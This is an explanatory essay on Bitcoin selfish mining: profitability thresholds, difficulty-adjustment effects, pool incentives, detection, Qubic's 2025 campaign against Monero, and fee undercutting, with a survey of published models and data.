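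The usual methods for finding an optimal strategy maximise a sum of rewards, but a selfish miner's payoff is a ratio, her share of the blocks in the chain. Sapirshtein and colleagues therefore start by guessing a share ρ. Each block that enters the chain scores 1 − ρ if it is hers and −ρ if it is someone else's. With a guess of 30%, her blocks score 0.7 and the others' score −0.3, so a miner who owns exactly 30% of the chain averages zero. The guess was too low if the best strategy averages more than zero, and too high if it averages less. A computer repeatedly halves the range of possible shares until it finds the highest one she can get.

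Branches can grow without limit, but a computer can only solve a model with a finite number of states. "Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin" therefore solves two versions of the model that stop when a branch reaches a set length, 75 blocks in most of the calculations. In one version, the attacker has to give up her branch at the limit. In the other, she receives more at the limit than she could have earned by continuing. Her true maximum revenue lies between the two results.

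The best strategy for a miner with 35% of the mining power and γ = 0 breaks the longest-chain rule. If she has one block, she keeps mining on her own branch when the honest miners have two and gives up when they have three. If she has four, she keeps mining when they have six and gives up when they have seven. The more blocks she has on a branch, the further she lets it fall behind before abandoning it, because abandoning it means losing them all.

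The best strategy earns only slightly more than Eyal and Sirer's. With γ = 0, a miner with exactly one third of the power earns one third of the blocks using Eyal and Sirer's strategy and 33.7% using the best one. At 47.5% of the power, the shares are 78.3% and 80.2%. Each of the selfish miner's blocks can displace at most one honest block, so a miner with a share α of the power can earn at most α/(1 − α) of the blocks, which is 42.9% for a miner with 30%. The miner can reach this limit only if γ = 1.

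The thresholds hardly move either. For γ = 0, the threshold falls from 0.333 to about 0.329, and for γ = ½ it stays at 0.25 under Bitcoin's present rule. The figure of 0.232 sometimes given for γ = ½ applies to a different rule, under which miners choose at random in every tie. That rule makes catching up from behind more attractive to the selfish miner, because half of the honest miners would then switch to her block. Under the present rule, they stay with the block they already have.

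### A threshold of zero, and free double-spends

Sapirshtein and colleagues also prove that when blocks take any time to travel, a miner of any size can gain by deviating from the protocol in some situations. Suppose that, after an accidental fork, a miner has k − 1 blocks on a branch and the public branch has k. If she follows the protocol, she abandons her branch and loses all k − 1 blocks. If she stays and finds the next two blocks before anyone else does, which has a chance of about α², she wins k + 1 blocks. By staying, she gives up a chance of about α to earn one block on the public branch. If k is large enough, her expected reward is higher if she stays.

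But k has to be very large. By this estimate, a miner with 10% of the power should wait for an accidental fork in which she has found nine blocks and the others ten, but nearly all of the forks in Biais and colleagues' data were a single block long. The theorem rules out a strict threshold above zero in a network with delays, but the profit it guarantees to a small miner is negligible. An ε-equilibrium, which allows tiny gains from deviating, is a more useful standard here.

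Nakamoto's catch-up formula gives the chance that one double-spending attempt succeeds, but an attacker can try repeatedly. She is normally deterred because each failure loses her the blocks on her secret branch. A miner above the selfish-mining threshold, however, already profits from withholding blocks. If her hidden blocks also contain payments that conflict with her public ones, a double-spend will occasionally succeed at no extra cost. A miner slightly below the threshold might still withhold blocks for the sake of these double-spends, so a threshold that counts only block rewards can be too high.

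### Proofs that honest mining is a best reply

Sapirshtein and colleagues' thresholds depend on a numerical solver, but others have looked for mathematical proofs. The first such attempt was *Blockchain Mining Games* (2016), by Kiayias and colleagues, which studied two simplified games. Later authors quote a range of 0.308 to 0.455 from it, which combines one bound from each game.

In the first game, miners publish every block immediately but can choose which block to build on. The threshold lies between 0.361 and 0.455, and numerical experiments suggest it is about 0.42. In the second game, a miner who finds a block must announce the find but can withhold the block itself, so that nobody else can build on it. For this game, Kiayias and colleagues prove only that the threshold is at least 0.308. They acknowledge that the second game has no counterpart in practice, where miners can hide even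 the fact that they have found a block.

The proof of the figure 0.361 starts from the moment when an honest miner has published one block and our miner has none. If it pays her to accept that block, she will never be in any other kind of fork, and honest mining is her best reply. Suppose instead that she ignores it and tries to build a rival branch. Kiayias and colleagues show that, for a miner of moderate size, this can make sense only if she would also carry on when she is two blocks behind. They then calculate the most that carrying on from there could be worth to her, compared with starting afresh:

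(2α² − (1 − α)³)/(1 − α)².

For α below 0.361, this value is negative. But the miner can always abandon her branch and start again, so her best plan can't be worth less than zero. By contradiction, she would not continue from two blocks behind, and therefore would not ignore the first block either.

The first game also qualifies the result of Kroll and colleagues, in whose model miners of any size have no reason to leave the longest chain. In this game, a miner with more than 45.5% of the power has a reason to leave it even though everyone publishes blocks immediately, because her payoff is her share of the chain, which rises when other miners' blocks go stale. Secrecy lowers the threshold for a profitable attack from 42% in this game to 32.9% in the full problem.

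### Closing the gap between the bounds

Sakurai and colleagues prove much tighter bounds and allow many more moves. A miner in their model can keep several private branches, publish any of her hidden blocks, stop mining for a while, or mine honestly with part of her equipment and deviate with the rest. They also split the tie share into γ⁺, which applies when the honest chain catches up with her, as in Eyal and Sirer's tie, and γ⁻, which applies when she catches up with the honest chain.

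The first step is to reduce the number of strategies to consider. A selfish miner can replace any strategy with one that uses only eight basic actions and earn at least as much. For example, it never helps her to publish a few blocks from a branch that is too short to compete with the public chain.

The second step gives a lower bound on the threshold. Suppose we score the game by giving her 1 for each of her blocks that enters the chain and charging her α each time the public chain grows by a block. An honest miner averages zero. Now we try to give every possible state a value, which is meant to be at least as large as any further score she could expect from it. The starting state has a value of zero. A state in which she has one hidden block must have a value of at least 1 − α, because she could publish the block immediately and score that much. In general, for every state and every action,

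value now ≥ expected score from the next step + expected value afterwards.

If nonnegative values satisfy all of these conditions, her expected total score can never rise above its starting value of zero, so no strategy can earn her more than a share α of the chain. The conditions are all linear inequalities, so the search for values is a linear programme, a standard problem that computers solve well. There are infinitely many states, so Sakurai and colleagues treat those with short branches one by one and cover the rest with simple formulas. They then look for the largest α at which the programme has a solution.

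The lack of a solution to the programme doesn't prove that a profitable deviation exists, so the upper bound comes from specific deviations whose profit can be calculated exactly. The first is Eyal and Sirer's strategy. In the second, the miner hides her first block and keeps trying to catch up if she falls behind. The third begins when someone else finds the first block and she refuses to accept it. In the last two, when her branch is two blocks behind, she abandons it if it is short but keeps extending it if it is long, much as in Sapirshtein and colleagues' optimal strategy. The smallest share of power at which any of these deviations is profitable is an upper bound on the threshold.

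Sakurai and colleagues computed both bounds for a million pairs of γ⁻ and γ⁺, using exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. The bounds never differed by more than 0.00000025. They also proved that the threshold cannot rise when either tie parameter rises, which lets them cover the pairs in between. For every possible pair, they can place the threshold within an interval narrower than 0.001. Their formulas give these values:

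| What happens in a tie | γ⁻ | γ⁺ | Threshold α* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest miners never side with her | 0 | 0 | 0.329 |
| Half side with her, but only if the honest chain caught up | 0 | ½ | 0.250 |
| Half side with her in every tie | ½ | ½ | 0.232 |
| All side with her if the honest chain caught up | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first three agree with Sapirshtein and colleagues' calculations, which used a different method. The question of when honest mining is a best reply is practically settled for a single deviator whose payoff is her share of the blocks, provided we know the tie parameters.

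### What the bounds leave out

The model assumes that blocks travel instantly. Sakurai and colleagues offer a correction for accidental forks. Suppose that a fraction s of the other miners' blocks goes stale by accident and that the deviating miner loses none this way. The honest miners then have less effective power, and the threshold becomes

α*ₛ = (1 − s)α*/(1 − sα*).

A threshold of 0.329 falls to 0.326 with the 1.69% fork rate that Decker and Wattenhofer measured in 2013. At the much lower rate that Maeda and colleagues cite, the threshold hardly changes. It would fall to about 0.307 in a faster network that lost a tenth of its honest blocks.

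The correction removes the accidentally stale blocks and then analyses the rest as before. It leaves out accidental forks in which the deviating miner has blocks of her own at stake. The zero-threshold result depends on those forks, so the two results don't contradict each other.

The model has other limits. The tie parameters are fixed, but in a real network they would vary with who found the honest block and where. The deviating miner cannot start a branch from before the point where her own blocks last connected with the public chain. Every block pays the same, so the model leaves out large fees. It also leaves out bribes, double-spends and the price of the coin. Finally, the set of miners is fixed and everyone except the deviator is honest, so the model cannot test Eyal and Sirer's most dramatic prediction, which concerns what happens when other miners react.

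### Would miners join a selfish pool?

Eyal and Sirer argue that selfish mining would destroy Bitcoin as a decentralised currency. Once a selfish pool is above the threshold, its members earn more than honest miners. Outsiders will want to join, and the members will welcome them because each member's income rises as the pool grows. The pool will therefore keep growing until it has a majority.

We can use the revenue formula to check the incentives. The table gives the share of blocks per unit of hash power inside and outside the pool, for γ = 0. If everyone were honest, each figure would be 1.

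| Selfish pool's hash power | Member's return | Outsider's return |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.65 | 1.09 |
| 30% | 0.91 | 1.04 |
| 35% | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| 40% | 1.21 | 0.86 |
| 45% | 1.45 | 0.63 |

An outsider who joins a pool with 35% of the power increases her return by about 7%, and one who joins a pool with 45% would more than double it. The members also gain from each newcomer, and their return approaches 2 as the pool approaches half of the power. Beyond that point the pool can take every block and newcomers would only dilute the members' income, so the pool would stop admitting miners soon after it reached a majority. Within the model, the argument is therefore sound for a pool that is already above the threshold.

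A pool would struggle to reach the profitable share while mining selfishly. With 20% of the power, a selfish pool that loses its ties would cost its members a third of their income, and they would do better to leave. The pool first needs a third of the power, or enough influence over the network to raise γ. It could reach the necessary size by growing honestly and then changing its strategy. That size is plausible, since Nayak and colleagues report that one pool, GHash.IO, had about 40% of the hash power for most of 2014 and briefly more than 51%.

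The argument also gives outsiders only two choices, to join or to carry on as before. They could instead form a selfish pool of their own, change how they break ties, or refuse to build on the pool's blocks. In practice the pool would have to attract members without provoking such a response. *Majority Is Not Enough* points out that a pool can disguise its size by using many addresses, and that it may want to hide its strategy to avoid criticism. But outsiders can't be attracted by an advantage they don't know about. The pool could pay better than its rivals without explaining why, although some miners would probably ask. Opponents could also join the pool and leak its hidden blocks. Eyal and Sirer expect the manager to catch them by showing different blocks to different members.

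The largest omission is the value of the coins. A miner who joins gets a bigger share of the rewards, but she helps to create a pool that may frighten users away, which would lower the value of both the coins and her machines. This may not matter much to a small miner, since her decision hardly affects the outcome and she gains by joining whatever the others do. A large miner or the pool's manager has more to lose. Eyal and Sirer accept that control by a single party may deter many users, but they do not analyse how a monopolist would behave. They also accept that some miners would stay honest on principle, but expect few to do so.

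The claim that rational miners *would* join until the pool had a majority is too strong. The calculation shows that they would have a reason to join if the pool were already large enough, if they could see the profit, and if the coin kept its value in the meantime. In places, the journal version makes a slightly weaker claim, describing the pool as growing "towards a majority". It suggests that hostile newcomers, miners who want to take over the currency, or popularity might give the pool a majority.

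### Several selfish miners at once

If all other miners are honest, honest mining is the best reply for a miner whose share of power is below the threshold α*. Once one miner deviates, the others face a different game, and a share below α* no longer guarantees this.

Suppose that miner A has 35% of the power and mines selfishly, with γ = 0. A then gets 36.7% of the chain, and miner B, who mines honestly with 30% of the power, gets only 29.2%. To decide whether to mine selfishly too, B has to compare 29.2%, not 30%, with what she could earn by withholding blocks against both A and the remaining honest miners. Eyal and Sirer's formula gives 27.3% for a selfish miner of her size, but that figure doesn't apply here because it assumes that all other miners are honest.

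The formula fails because a lead of two is no longer safe. Suppose A and B each have two hidden blocks when an honest miner publishes one. A publishes both of hers to override it, and B responds by publishing her own two. The honest block is now stale, and A and B are tied, so one of them will lose two blocks. If B had three hidden blocks, she could override A. Neither can see how many blocks the other is hiding, so each has to guess when to publish.

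Rival selfish miners, the subject of *Competing (Semi)-Selfish Miners in Bitcoin* (2019), affect each other in two opposite ways. Each destroys honest blocks, which makes honest mining less profitable for the other, but each also puts the other's hidden blocks at risk. Which effect is stronger depends on their shares and on who wins ties. In the extreme case of Mueller-Frank and colleagues' game, all miners build only on their own blocks, and everyone but the largest ends up with nothing. A miner who sees a rival withholding blocks may therefore have reason to do the same, but she cannot count on gaining from it.

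## Whether a larger share of blocks means more money

A miner's share of the chain doesn't show how much money she earns. A selfish miner with 35% of the hash power who loses every tie (γ = 0) gets 36.7% of the chain, but fewer blocks than she would get by mining honestly. Her larger share can bring her more money only if the difficulty falls, so that the network produces blocks faster.

*On profitability of selfish mining* (Grunspan and Pérez-Marco, 2018) measures a miner's income per unit of time. Her machines run at full capacity whether she publishes her blocks or hides them, so her hourly costs are the same, and the strategy with the higher hourly revenue is more profitable.

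### Before the difficulty falls

At a given difficulty, an honest miner with a share α of the mining power earns α blocks every ten minutes on average. Withholding blocks can't earn her more, because it doesn't help her find them faster. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco conclude that honest mining is the best strategy as long as the difficulty stays the same, which agrees with the result of Badertscher and colleagues for a fixed difficulty.

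They therefore describe selfish mining as an attack on the difficulty adjustment. The software estimates the network's computing power from the blocks in the chain and ignores stale blocks. When a selfish miner makes many blocks go stale, the estimate is too low and the software makes the puzzle too easy.

### How long the miner has to wait

To see how long it takes to recover the early losses, take the miner with 35% of the hash power and γ = 0 again. Suppose she starts just after a difficulty adjustment and never stops. Everyone else keeps mining honestly, blocks travel instantly, and the total hash power, block reward and coin price stay constant.

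Only 752 of every 1,000 blocks enter the chain, so the miners have to find 1.33 blocks to add one. The first 2,016 blocks of the chain take 18.6 days instead of 14. In that time,

her blocks from selfish mining = 0.3665 × 2,016 = 739,

her blocks from honest mining = 0.35 × 1.330 × 2,016 = 939.

She has earned 0.276 blocks per ten minutes instead of 0.35 and is 200 blocks behind. At a reward of 3.16 bitcoins per block and a price of $110,000 per bitcoin, the shortfall is about $69 million.

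The difficulty now falls by a quarter, and the chain again grows by one block every ten minutes. She earns 0.367 blocks every ten minutes, or 33 more blocks per two-week period than she would by mining honestly. She needs six periods to make up the 200 blocks, so she breaks even about 103 days after she started.

Grunspan and Pérez-Marco's formulas simplify to a short expression for the number n of further periods:

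n = (1 − γ)(1 − 2α) / (3α + γ(1 − 2α) − 1).

The denominator is positive only above the threshold for selfish mining. Just above that threshold, it is close to zero, so the wait is extremely long.

| Hash power | Tie share γ | Blocks behind at first adjustment | Blocks gained per later period | Time to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 0 | 204 | 13 | 35 weeks |
| 35% | 0 | 200 | 33 | 15 weeks |
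| 40% | 0 | 169 | 169 | 5 weeks |
| 45% | 0 | 116 | 407 | 4 weeks |
| 30% | ½ | 108 | 54 | 7 weeks |

A small miner with excellent connections also has to wait a long time. The wait is ten weeks with 10% of the mining power and γ = 0.9, and nearly two years with 1% and γ = 0.99.

Doger and Ulukus (*Incentive Attacks in BTC*, 2025) extend the calculation to riskier strategies that win a larger share of the chain. These strategies make more blocks go stale, so the miner loses more before the first adjustment and usually takes longer to recover the loss. The strategy that wins the largest share is therefore not always best for a miner who plans to stop after a few months.

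### Attempts to shorten the wait

A miner might withhold blocks for one period and then mine honestly for the next, while the puzzle is easy. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco analyse this strategy, called intermittent selfish mining, in *Profit lag and alternate network mining* (2020). The honest phase brings quick money, but it also raises the difficulty again, so the miner has to pay for another reduction.

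With 35% of the power and γ = 0, the miner earns 0.344 blocks per ten minutes over the two phases together, less than she would from honest mining. The threshold rises from one third to 36.5%. Whenever the intermittent strategy beats honest mining, withholding continuously earns even more in the long run. Doger and Ulukus also examine a version in which the miner withholds for half of every period. This halves both the initial loss and the later gains, so she has to wait about as long.

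Our miner can avoid the initial loss, without hiding any blocks, by switching between coins. Bitcoin Cash, a smaller network that split off from Bitcoin, uses the same kind of puzzle. If she moves there for one Bitcoin difficulty period, Bitcoin's next 2,016 blocks take 21.5 days, and the difficulty falls by 35%. She then returns, and the following 2,016 blocks take only 9.1 days. If Bitcoin Cash pays as much per hour as Bitcoin normally does, her average income is 16% higher than if she had stayed on Bitcoin.

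Grunspan and Pérez-Marco state that switching is more profitable than selfish mining for a miner of any size, but their proof omits a factor of α in the income from switching. With that factor restored, selfish mining becomes more profitable once the miner has about 39% of the mining power when γ = 0, and at a smaller share if the miner wins some ties. Doger and Ulukus also find that each strategy is better for some miners.

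The 16% figure is also optimistic. Bitcoin Cash could hardly take on a third of Bitcoin's mining power without paying less per machine. Doger and Ulukus add that the miners who stay on Bitcoin gain as much per unit of power as the one who switches, and these profits would attract new miners. In their long-run model, when switching is the best strategy, it makes a miner less than 10% more efficient than her rivals.

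### When prices and miners can change

Mueller-Frank and colleagues defend the share of blocks as the right payoff. They argue that the number of blocks is arbitrary because a software change could double it without making anyone richer, much as a stock split doubles the number of shares. They also assume that miners plan for the long term. This defence is good once the difficulty has settled, because the chain then grows at a fixed rate and a larger share means more coins per week. It doesn't help a miner who has to survive the first period.

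In that period, the miner with 35% earns 21% less than usual. Her costs cancel out when we compare two strategies, but she still has to pay them. If free entry has pushed miners' profits down to, say, a tenth of their revenue, she loses money every hour until the difficulty falls. *On the profitability of selfish blockchain mining under consideration of ruin* (2020) examines the risk that a miner will run out of money before a strategy pays off.

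The honest miners fare worse. Their income falls by 27% in the first period and stays 2.5% below normal afterwards. Some may switch off their machines or move to another coin, which would increase the selfish miner's share of the power. Doger and Ulukus therefore assume that in the long run either enough miners leave or the coin's price changes enough for the remaining honest miners to break even. They then compare the selfish miner's return with that of the honest miners:

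long-run efficiency = (her share of the chain ÷ her share of the power) ÷ (the others' share of the chain ÷ their share of the power).

For the miner with 35% of the power and γ = 0, the result is 1.07, a 7% advantage. With 40% and γ = ½, her advantage is 66%, and Doger and Ulukus calculate that a riskier strategy would raise it to 95%.

Grunspan and Pérez-Marco propose counting stale blocks when adjusting the difficulty. Selfish mining would then no longer lower the difficulty, and it would always earn less per hour than honest mining. Doger and Ulukus object that the honest miners would lose even more and might leave. Both arguments are sound, but they concern different attackers. The remedy removes the motive for a miner who wants more income at current prices and with current competitors. It might not deter one who can afford to lose money until her competitors give up.

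A fall in the coin's price can also cancel the gain. Once the difficulty has fallen, our miner with 35% of the hash power earns 4.7% more coins than she would by mining honestly, so a lasting price fall of 4.5% would wipe out the gain even if she had lost nothing at the start. For a miner with 40% and γ = 0, the price would have to fall by 17%. Users have reason to worry because a quarter or more of all blocks go stale and confirmations become less reliable. None of the models above predicts how far the price would fall.

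### Finding withheld blocks in the records

Users can react to selfish mining only if they notice it, and in its plain form it is easy to notice. If an honest miner mines 36.7% of the blocks in the chain, 36.7% of her blocks are directly followed by another of hers. Our selfish miner publishes her blocks in batches, so by the same model about 71% of her blocks in the chain are directly followed by another of hers.

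Little selfish mining has been found on Bitcoin, but Mueller-Frank and colleagues point to evidence from other networks. Li, Campajola and Tessone, in *Statistical detection of selfish mining in proof-of-work blockchain systems* (2024), found patterns consistent with it in several of them, most strongly in Monacoin and Bitcoin Cash. These patterns suggest selfish mining but don't prove it. When a miner's block is slow to reach others, she has a head start on mining the next one, which can produce extra runs of consecutive blocks without any withholding. The patterns also don't show whether the miner made money.

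The absence of a pattern in stale blocks is not conclusive either. Bahrani and Weinberg argue in *Undetectable Selfish Mining* (2024) that a miner can time its withholding so that stale blocks appear just as they would in an honest network with longer delays. Someone who measured the delays directly could still notice that more blocks were going stale than those delays would explain.

### Qubic's campaign against Monero

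In 2025 a mining pool announced that it was mining selfishly, which gave researchers a rare chance to compare the theory with practice. The attacker was Qubic, a separate blockchain network led by Sergey Ivancheglo, and its target was Monero, a currency that hides who pays whom. Monero adds a block about every two minutes, and people can mine it on ordinary computer processors. According to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, Ivancheglo announced a plan in July to capture 51% of Monero's hash power during August.

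Qubic attracted miners by offering them three times what they could earn from Monero, according to Rekt's *Hashrate Heist or Hype?*. Qubic would sell the Monero they mined, spend half of the proceeds on buying and destroying its own tokens, and pay miners the other half as a bonus. Half of the proceeds couldn't triple miners' income, so most of the promised pay had to come from Qubic's own token. Some Monero users alleged that Qubic was renting hash power, but The Block's *Qubic's bid for 51% of Monero's hashrate sparks controversy* reported no definitive evidence of this.

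In August, Qubic declared a "51% takeover". In *The Qubic Minority Report*, Deshe checked the 24 hours up to noon on 12 August. The Qubic community paid for his analysis, although he was one of its harshest critics. Using a key from Ivancheglo, he proved that 250 of the 699 blocks added to the chain in that period, or 36%, had paid Qubic's wallet. Since selfish mining can inflate a pool's share of the chain, he concluded only that Qubic had at least 28% of the hash power, and he considered a majority implausible. If Qubic lost nearly all of its ties, as later measurements suggest, Eyal and Sirer's formula gives it about 35% of the hash power.

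Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, studied the campaign up to 17 October. Monero's blocks don't show who mined them, so they combined several kinds of evidence. They looked for a telltale format in a spare field of the blocks, recorded the jobs that Qubic sent to its miners, and used data that Monero volunteers had collected from Qubic's network. They then checked the results against keys that Qubic disclosed at the end of each week.

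Qubic mined 13,782 of the 58,944 blocks observed, or 23.4%. Its share passed 50% in some hours, but never reached 51% over a day or a week.

Lee and Kim identified ten periods of probable selfish mining. They looked for stretches of at least four hours with two or more stale blocks in every hour, and merged stretches that were close together. The next table compares Qubic's estimated power with its results. The last column shows Qubic's blocks in the chain divided by the number Monero should have produced in that time, so an honest miner's figure would match her share of the power.

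| Period | Share of hash power | Share of the chain | Blocks earned, as a share of normal output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 35.3% | 38.0% | 33.9% |
| Third | 33.8% | 35.9% | 35.5% |
| Eighth (the longest) | 26.1% | 22.9% | 22.6% |
| All ten | 28.3% | 25.8% | 25.1% |

In the first period, Qubic's share of the chain was larger than its share of the mining power, yet it earned fewer blocks than it would have by mining honestly, because the whole chain had slowed down. Over all ten periods, both its share of the chain and its number of blocks were lower than honest mining would have brought. Its share of the power averaged below one third, and it lost nearly every tie in which an honest miner found the deciding block. Lee and Kim attribute these losses to delay, since Qubic's blocks tended to reach other nodes after the competing ones. For a miner in this position, Eyal and Sirer's formula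 predicts 24.6% of the chain, close to the 25.8% that Qubic achieved.

Over the whole campaign, 3,007 blocks in the data went stale. Qubic had 23% of the mining power but mined 1,227 of these blocks, or 41%. Some of its losses were mistakes. At eleven heights, Qubic's miners found two competing blocks, and at least one of each pair was wasted. Qubic also varied its strategy. In the longest period, it often published its blocks while it still led by two, which avoided ties but gave up some of the possible gain.

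Monero adjusts its difficulty continuously, so Qubic didn't have to wait two weeks for the puzzle to become easier. Lee and Kim estimate that the lower difficulty earned it 462 extra blocks in the intervals between the ten periods. Even so, it earned 11,045 blocks over the periods and intervals combined, 4.0% fewer than the 11,505 it could have expected from honest mining.

To counter Qubic, Monero's supporters monitored its internal messages, reconstructed some of its hidden blocks, and tried to publish them early. Qubic responded by encrypting the messages and later by leaving transactions out of them, so that outsiders could not complete the blocks in time. Lee and Kim couldn't determine whether the early releases had cost Qubic any income.

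The attack disrupted Monero even without a majority of the hash rate. ForkLog's *Monero Experiences Largest Block Reorganisation in 12 Years* (2025) reported that a hidden branch replaced 18 blocks and invalidated 117 transactions on 14 September. Monero's usual wait of ten confirmations didn't protect those transactions, according to bitbank's Japanese report *Monero上で18ブロックの再編成が発生 約117件の取引が無効化*. ForkLog named Qubic as the source, but bitbank reported that Ivancheglo had denied any involvement. The depth of the reorganisation doesn't show that the attacker had a majority. In Eyal and Sirer's model, a miner with 28% of the hash rate who continuously withheld blocks would replace 18 or more blocks at once about every six weeks at Monero's block rate.

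*Monero Jumps 7% Despite 18-Block Reorg and Security Concerns* (Oramas, 2025) reports that Monero's price rose by 7.4% in the hours after the reorganisation. Between 1 August and 17 October, it fell by only 1.0%, while Qubic's token lost 43%. If Qubic hoped to raise the value of its token, it had no lasting success, though Lee and Kim note that the publicity may have had some value. Mining rewards alone don't explain why the campaign continued. Qubic's payments to miners show how a pool can attract mining power to a strategy that loses money on the attacked network.

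### Why Bitcoin has seen so little

Grunspan and Pérez-Marco think that the initial loss explains why nobody has carried out selfish mining. They argue that no miner would accept several weeks of losses in the hope that nothing else changes. This is convincing for a miner just above the threshold, who might wait eight months to break even, but less so for a large pool. A miner with 40% of the hash power breaks even in five weeks, even if honest miners never build on its block in a tie, and GHash.IO briefly had more than half of Bitcoin's hash power in 2014. Doger and Ulukus also describe an attack on mining pools that can be profitable from the first day, because the attacker collects part of the reward for blocks that others found.

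Few miners have been large enough, however. A miner who loses her ties needs about a third of the network's mining power, and in March 2026 the Foundry pool had roughly that much. But most of a pool's power belongs to its members, who could leave during the weeks of low income or as soon as they learned what the manager was doing. The pool would then fall below the threshold.

Fear of a falling price probably matters as well, since a small drop would cancel the gain for a miner near the threshold. Monero's experience shows that a drop is not certain, even after a public attack. But Bitcoin miners can't be sure that Bitcoin users would react the same way, and they have far more invested in equipment useful only for mining.

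Some selfish mining may also have gone unnoticed. Sustained withholding by a miner with a third of the mining power would be hard to miss, but a few hours might look like a network fault. Some smaller networks let miners reuse the work they do for Bitcoin, and their records preserve traces of stale Bitcoin blocks. *Introducing the Merge Mining Monitor* (2026) reported an unusually large number of stale blocks from Foundry in these records on 11 and 12 September 2025, but the cause had not yet been investigated. Either withheld blocks that lost their races or a bad connection could have produced such a cluster.

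## Rewards that vary from block to block

The thresholds so far assume that every block pays the same. Under that assumption, a miner has no reason to target one rival's block over another, and mining is worth as much one second after a block as ten minutes after it. Fees make both untrue, because a block found after a long wait usually collects more fees than one found after a few seconds. If the block with more fees goes stale, its payments become available again, and whoever mines the replacement can collect those fees.

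At present this hardly matters. Kılıç and Akar (2026), in *Capital Costs Protect the Network*, put average fees at 0.0211 bitcoins per block between 11 July and 3 October 2026. The subsidy was 3.125 bitcoins, so fees made up 0.67% of miners' income. They had briefly been more important, but The Block's *2026 Bitcoin Mining Outlook* (2025) reports a fall from about 7% to about 1% as a boom in activity in 2024 faded. The subsidy will next halve in 2028. If fees stayed at their 2026 level in bitcoins, they would overtake the subsidy in 2056:

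| From | Subsidy per block, in bitcoins | Fees as a share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.125 | 0.7% |
| 2028 | 1.563 | 1.3% |
| 2040 | 0.195 | 10% |
| 2052 | 0.024 | 46% |
| 2056 | 0.012 | 63% |

The dates are only illustrative. Over the past decade, fees fell from about 0.28 to 0.02 bitcoins per block, but they grew in dollars because the price of a bitcoin rose from about $400 to $72,000. Nobody knows whether either trend will continue.

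### Undercutting a rich block

Carlsten, Kalodner and colleagues (2016), in *On the Instability of Bitcoin Without the Block Reward*, ask how miners would behave with no subsidy. In their model, fees arrive at a constant rate, messages travel instantly, and every block has room for all waiting payments. Blocks still differ in value because the time between them is random.

Suppose the latest block collected 100 in fees, and new payments offering another 5 in fees have arrived since. A miner who extends this block can earn 5. If she instead builds a replacement on the block before it, 105 in fees are available. She can take 55 and leave 50 so that the next miner will want to build on her block. Forking a block with high fees and leaving some of them unclaimed to attract other miners is called undercutting.

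Whether it works depends on the other miners. If they all stay with the block they heard of first, her replacement almost certainly goes stale. But some may be petty compliant, meaning that they follow the rules except in a tie, when they choose the branch that leaves them more fees. They can collect 50 on her branch and only 5 on the other. Let p be the fraction of the hash power that is petty compliant, and suppose that she is too small to have much chance of finding the next block herself. If nobody would undercut a block worth 5, her expected fees from finding a block are

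extending: 5,

undercutting: 55p.

Undercutting pays if p exceeds 1/11, or 9%. With a subsidy of 100 per block, the comparison would be 105 against 155p, and p would have to exceed 68%. The subsidy protects the chain because a miner who undercuts risks losing the subsidy. At 2026 levels, even a block with twice the average fees would be worth undercutting only if about 99% of the power were petty compliant.

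A miner gives up nothing by being petty compliant, since the longest-chain rule allows either branch in a tie. In Carlsten and colleagues' simulations, petty-compliant miners always earned more than standard miners when delays produced natural forks. Petty compliance does little harm by itself, but it gives other miners a reason to create forks.

An undercutter then has to decide how much to take, because a block that takes too much invites someone else to undercut it. Carlsten and colleagues simulated 200 miners who each took a fixed fraction of the available fees and learned from experience which fraction paid best. The simulation ignored who owned each block, so that miners behaved as if they were negligibly small. The best reply was always to take slightly less than the others did, so the smallest fraction eventually won. With eight large miners, more moderate strategies prevailed, because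 a large miner has a fair chance of finding two blocks in a row, and the second secures the first.

If miners can use more flexible rules, the undercutting can settle into an equilibrium. Measure fees in units of the average amount that arrives between blocks, and let x be the amount available. For a suitable constant y (any value up to about 0.2), each miner takes

f(x) = x, if x ≤ y,

f(x) = −W₀(−y·e^(x − 2y)), if x is between y and 2y − ln y − 1,

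f(x) = 1, if x is larger,

where W₀(z) is the solution w ≥ −1 of the equation we^w = z. With y = 0.1, a miner takes everything if the available fees are at most 0.1, only 0.30 if they are 1, and exactly 1 if they are 1.5 or more. (When she undercuts, she must also take no more than the block she replaces.) Each amount balances a larger reward against a greater risk of being undercut.

Miners never take more than 1 in payments per block, but more than 1 often arrives between blocks, so unclaimed payments accumulate. After n blocks, the expected backlog is proportional to √n. Once the backlog is large, miners take exactly 1 per block and none gains by undercutting, but users wait longer and longer. The proof covers only negligibly small miners who never go back more than one block.

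These miners are all strategic, and many real ones might not bother. Suppose that a fraction d of the power always follows the standard rule, the rest is petty compliant, and one small miner considers undercutting whenever the latest block holds more fees than are waiting. The two amounts are independent and average 1 each. The larger of them averages 3/2, and each is equally likely to be the larger, so both cases contribute 3/4 to her expected reward. An undercut succeeds with probability 1 − d, which gives

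3/4 + (1 − d) × 3/4.

If she always extends the latest block, her expected reward is 1. Undercutting is therefore profitable as long as d is below two thirds. A large majority of miners would have to be obedient to stop it.

### Would a queue of payments prevent it?

MIT Media Lab's *Bitcoin Security in Absence of Block Rewards* objects that Carlsten and colleagues considered only one pattern of fees, based on what they saw in 2016. The assumption that fees arrive steadily is deliberately favourable, and irregular arrivals would make some blocks even richer. The assumption that blocks have unlimited room matters more. If blocks are full, some payments always have to wait, so the next block is never empty and miners gain less by replacing the last one.

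Carlsten and colleagues accept that a queue would weaken undercutting but doubt that it would end it. Of 1,000 blocks they examined in July 2016, 702 were full, yet the fees in the full blocks ranged from 0.03 to 4.51 bitcoins. Kılıç and Akar's data also support this view. Blocks were 98% full on average in 2026, but most of the queued payments offered low fees. They estimate that a block found immediately after another would collect about 0.0045 bitcoins in fees, and that each further ten minutes would add 0.0154. A queue of high-fee payments would even out the rewards better, but users would have to put up with permanent congestion.

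Some evidence suggests that miners already respond to differences in fees. Schär, Thürkauf and Yermack (2026), in *Unruly by Design*, used records of waiting payments from 2017 to 2025. When a block had collected far more fees than the next one could, rival blocks at the same height were more common and the next block took longer to appear. We would expect both if some miners were trying to replace the high-fee block, but the regressions show only an association, not what any particular miner intended. Thürkauf describes the effect as small today because the subsidy still makes up most of the reward.

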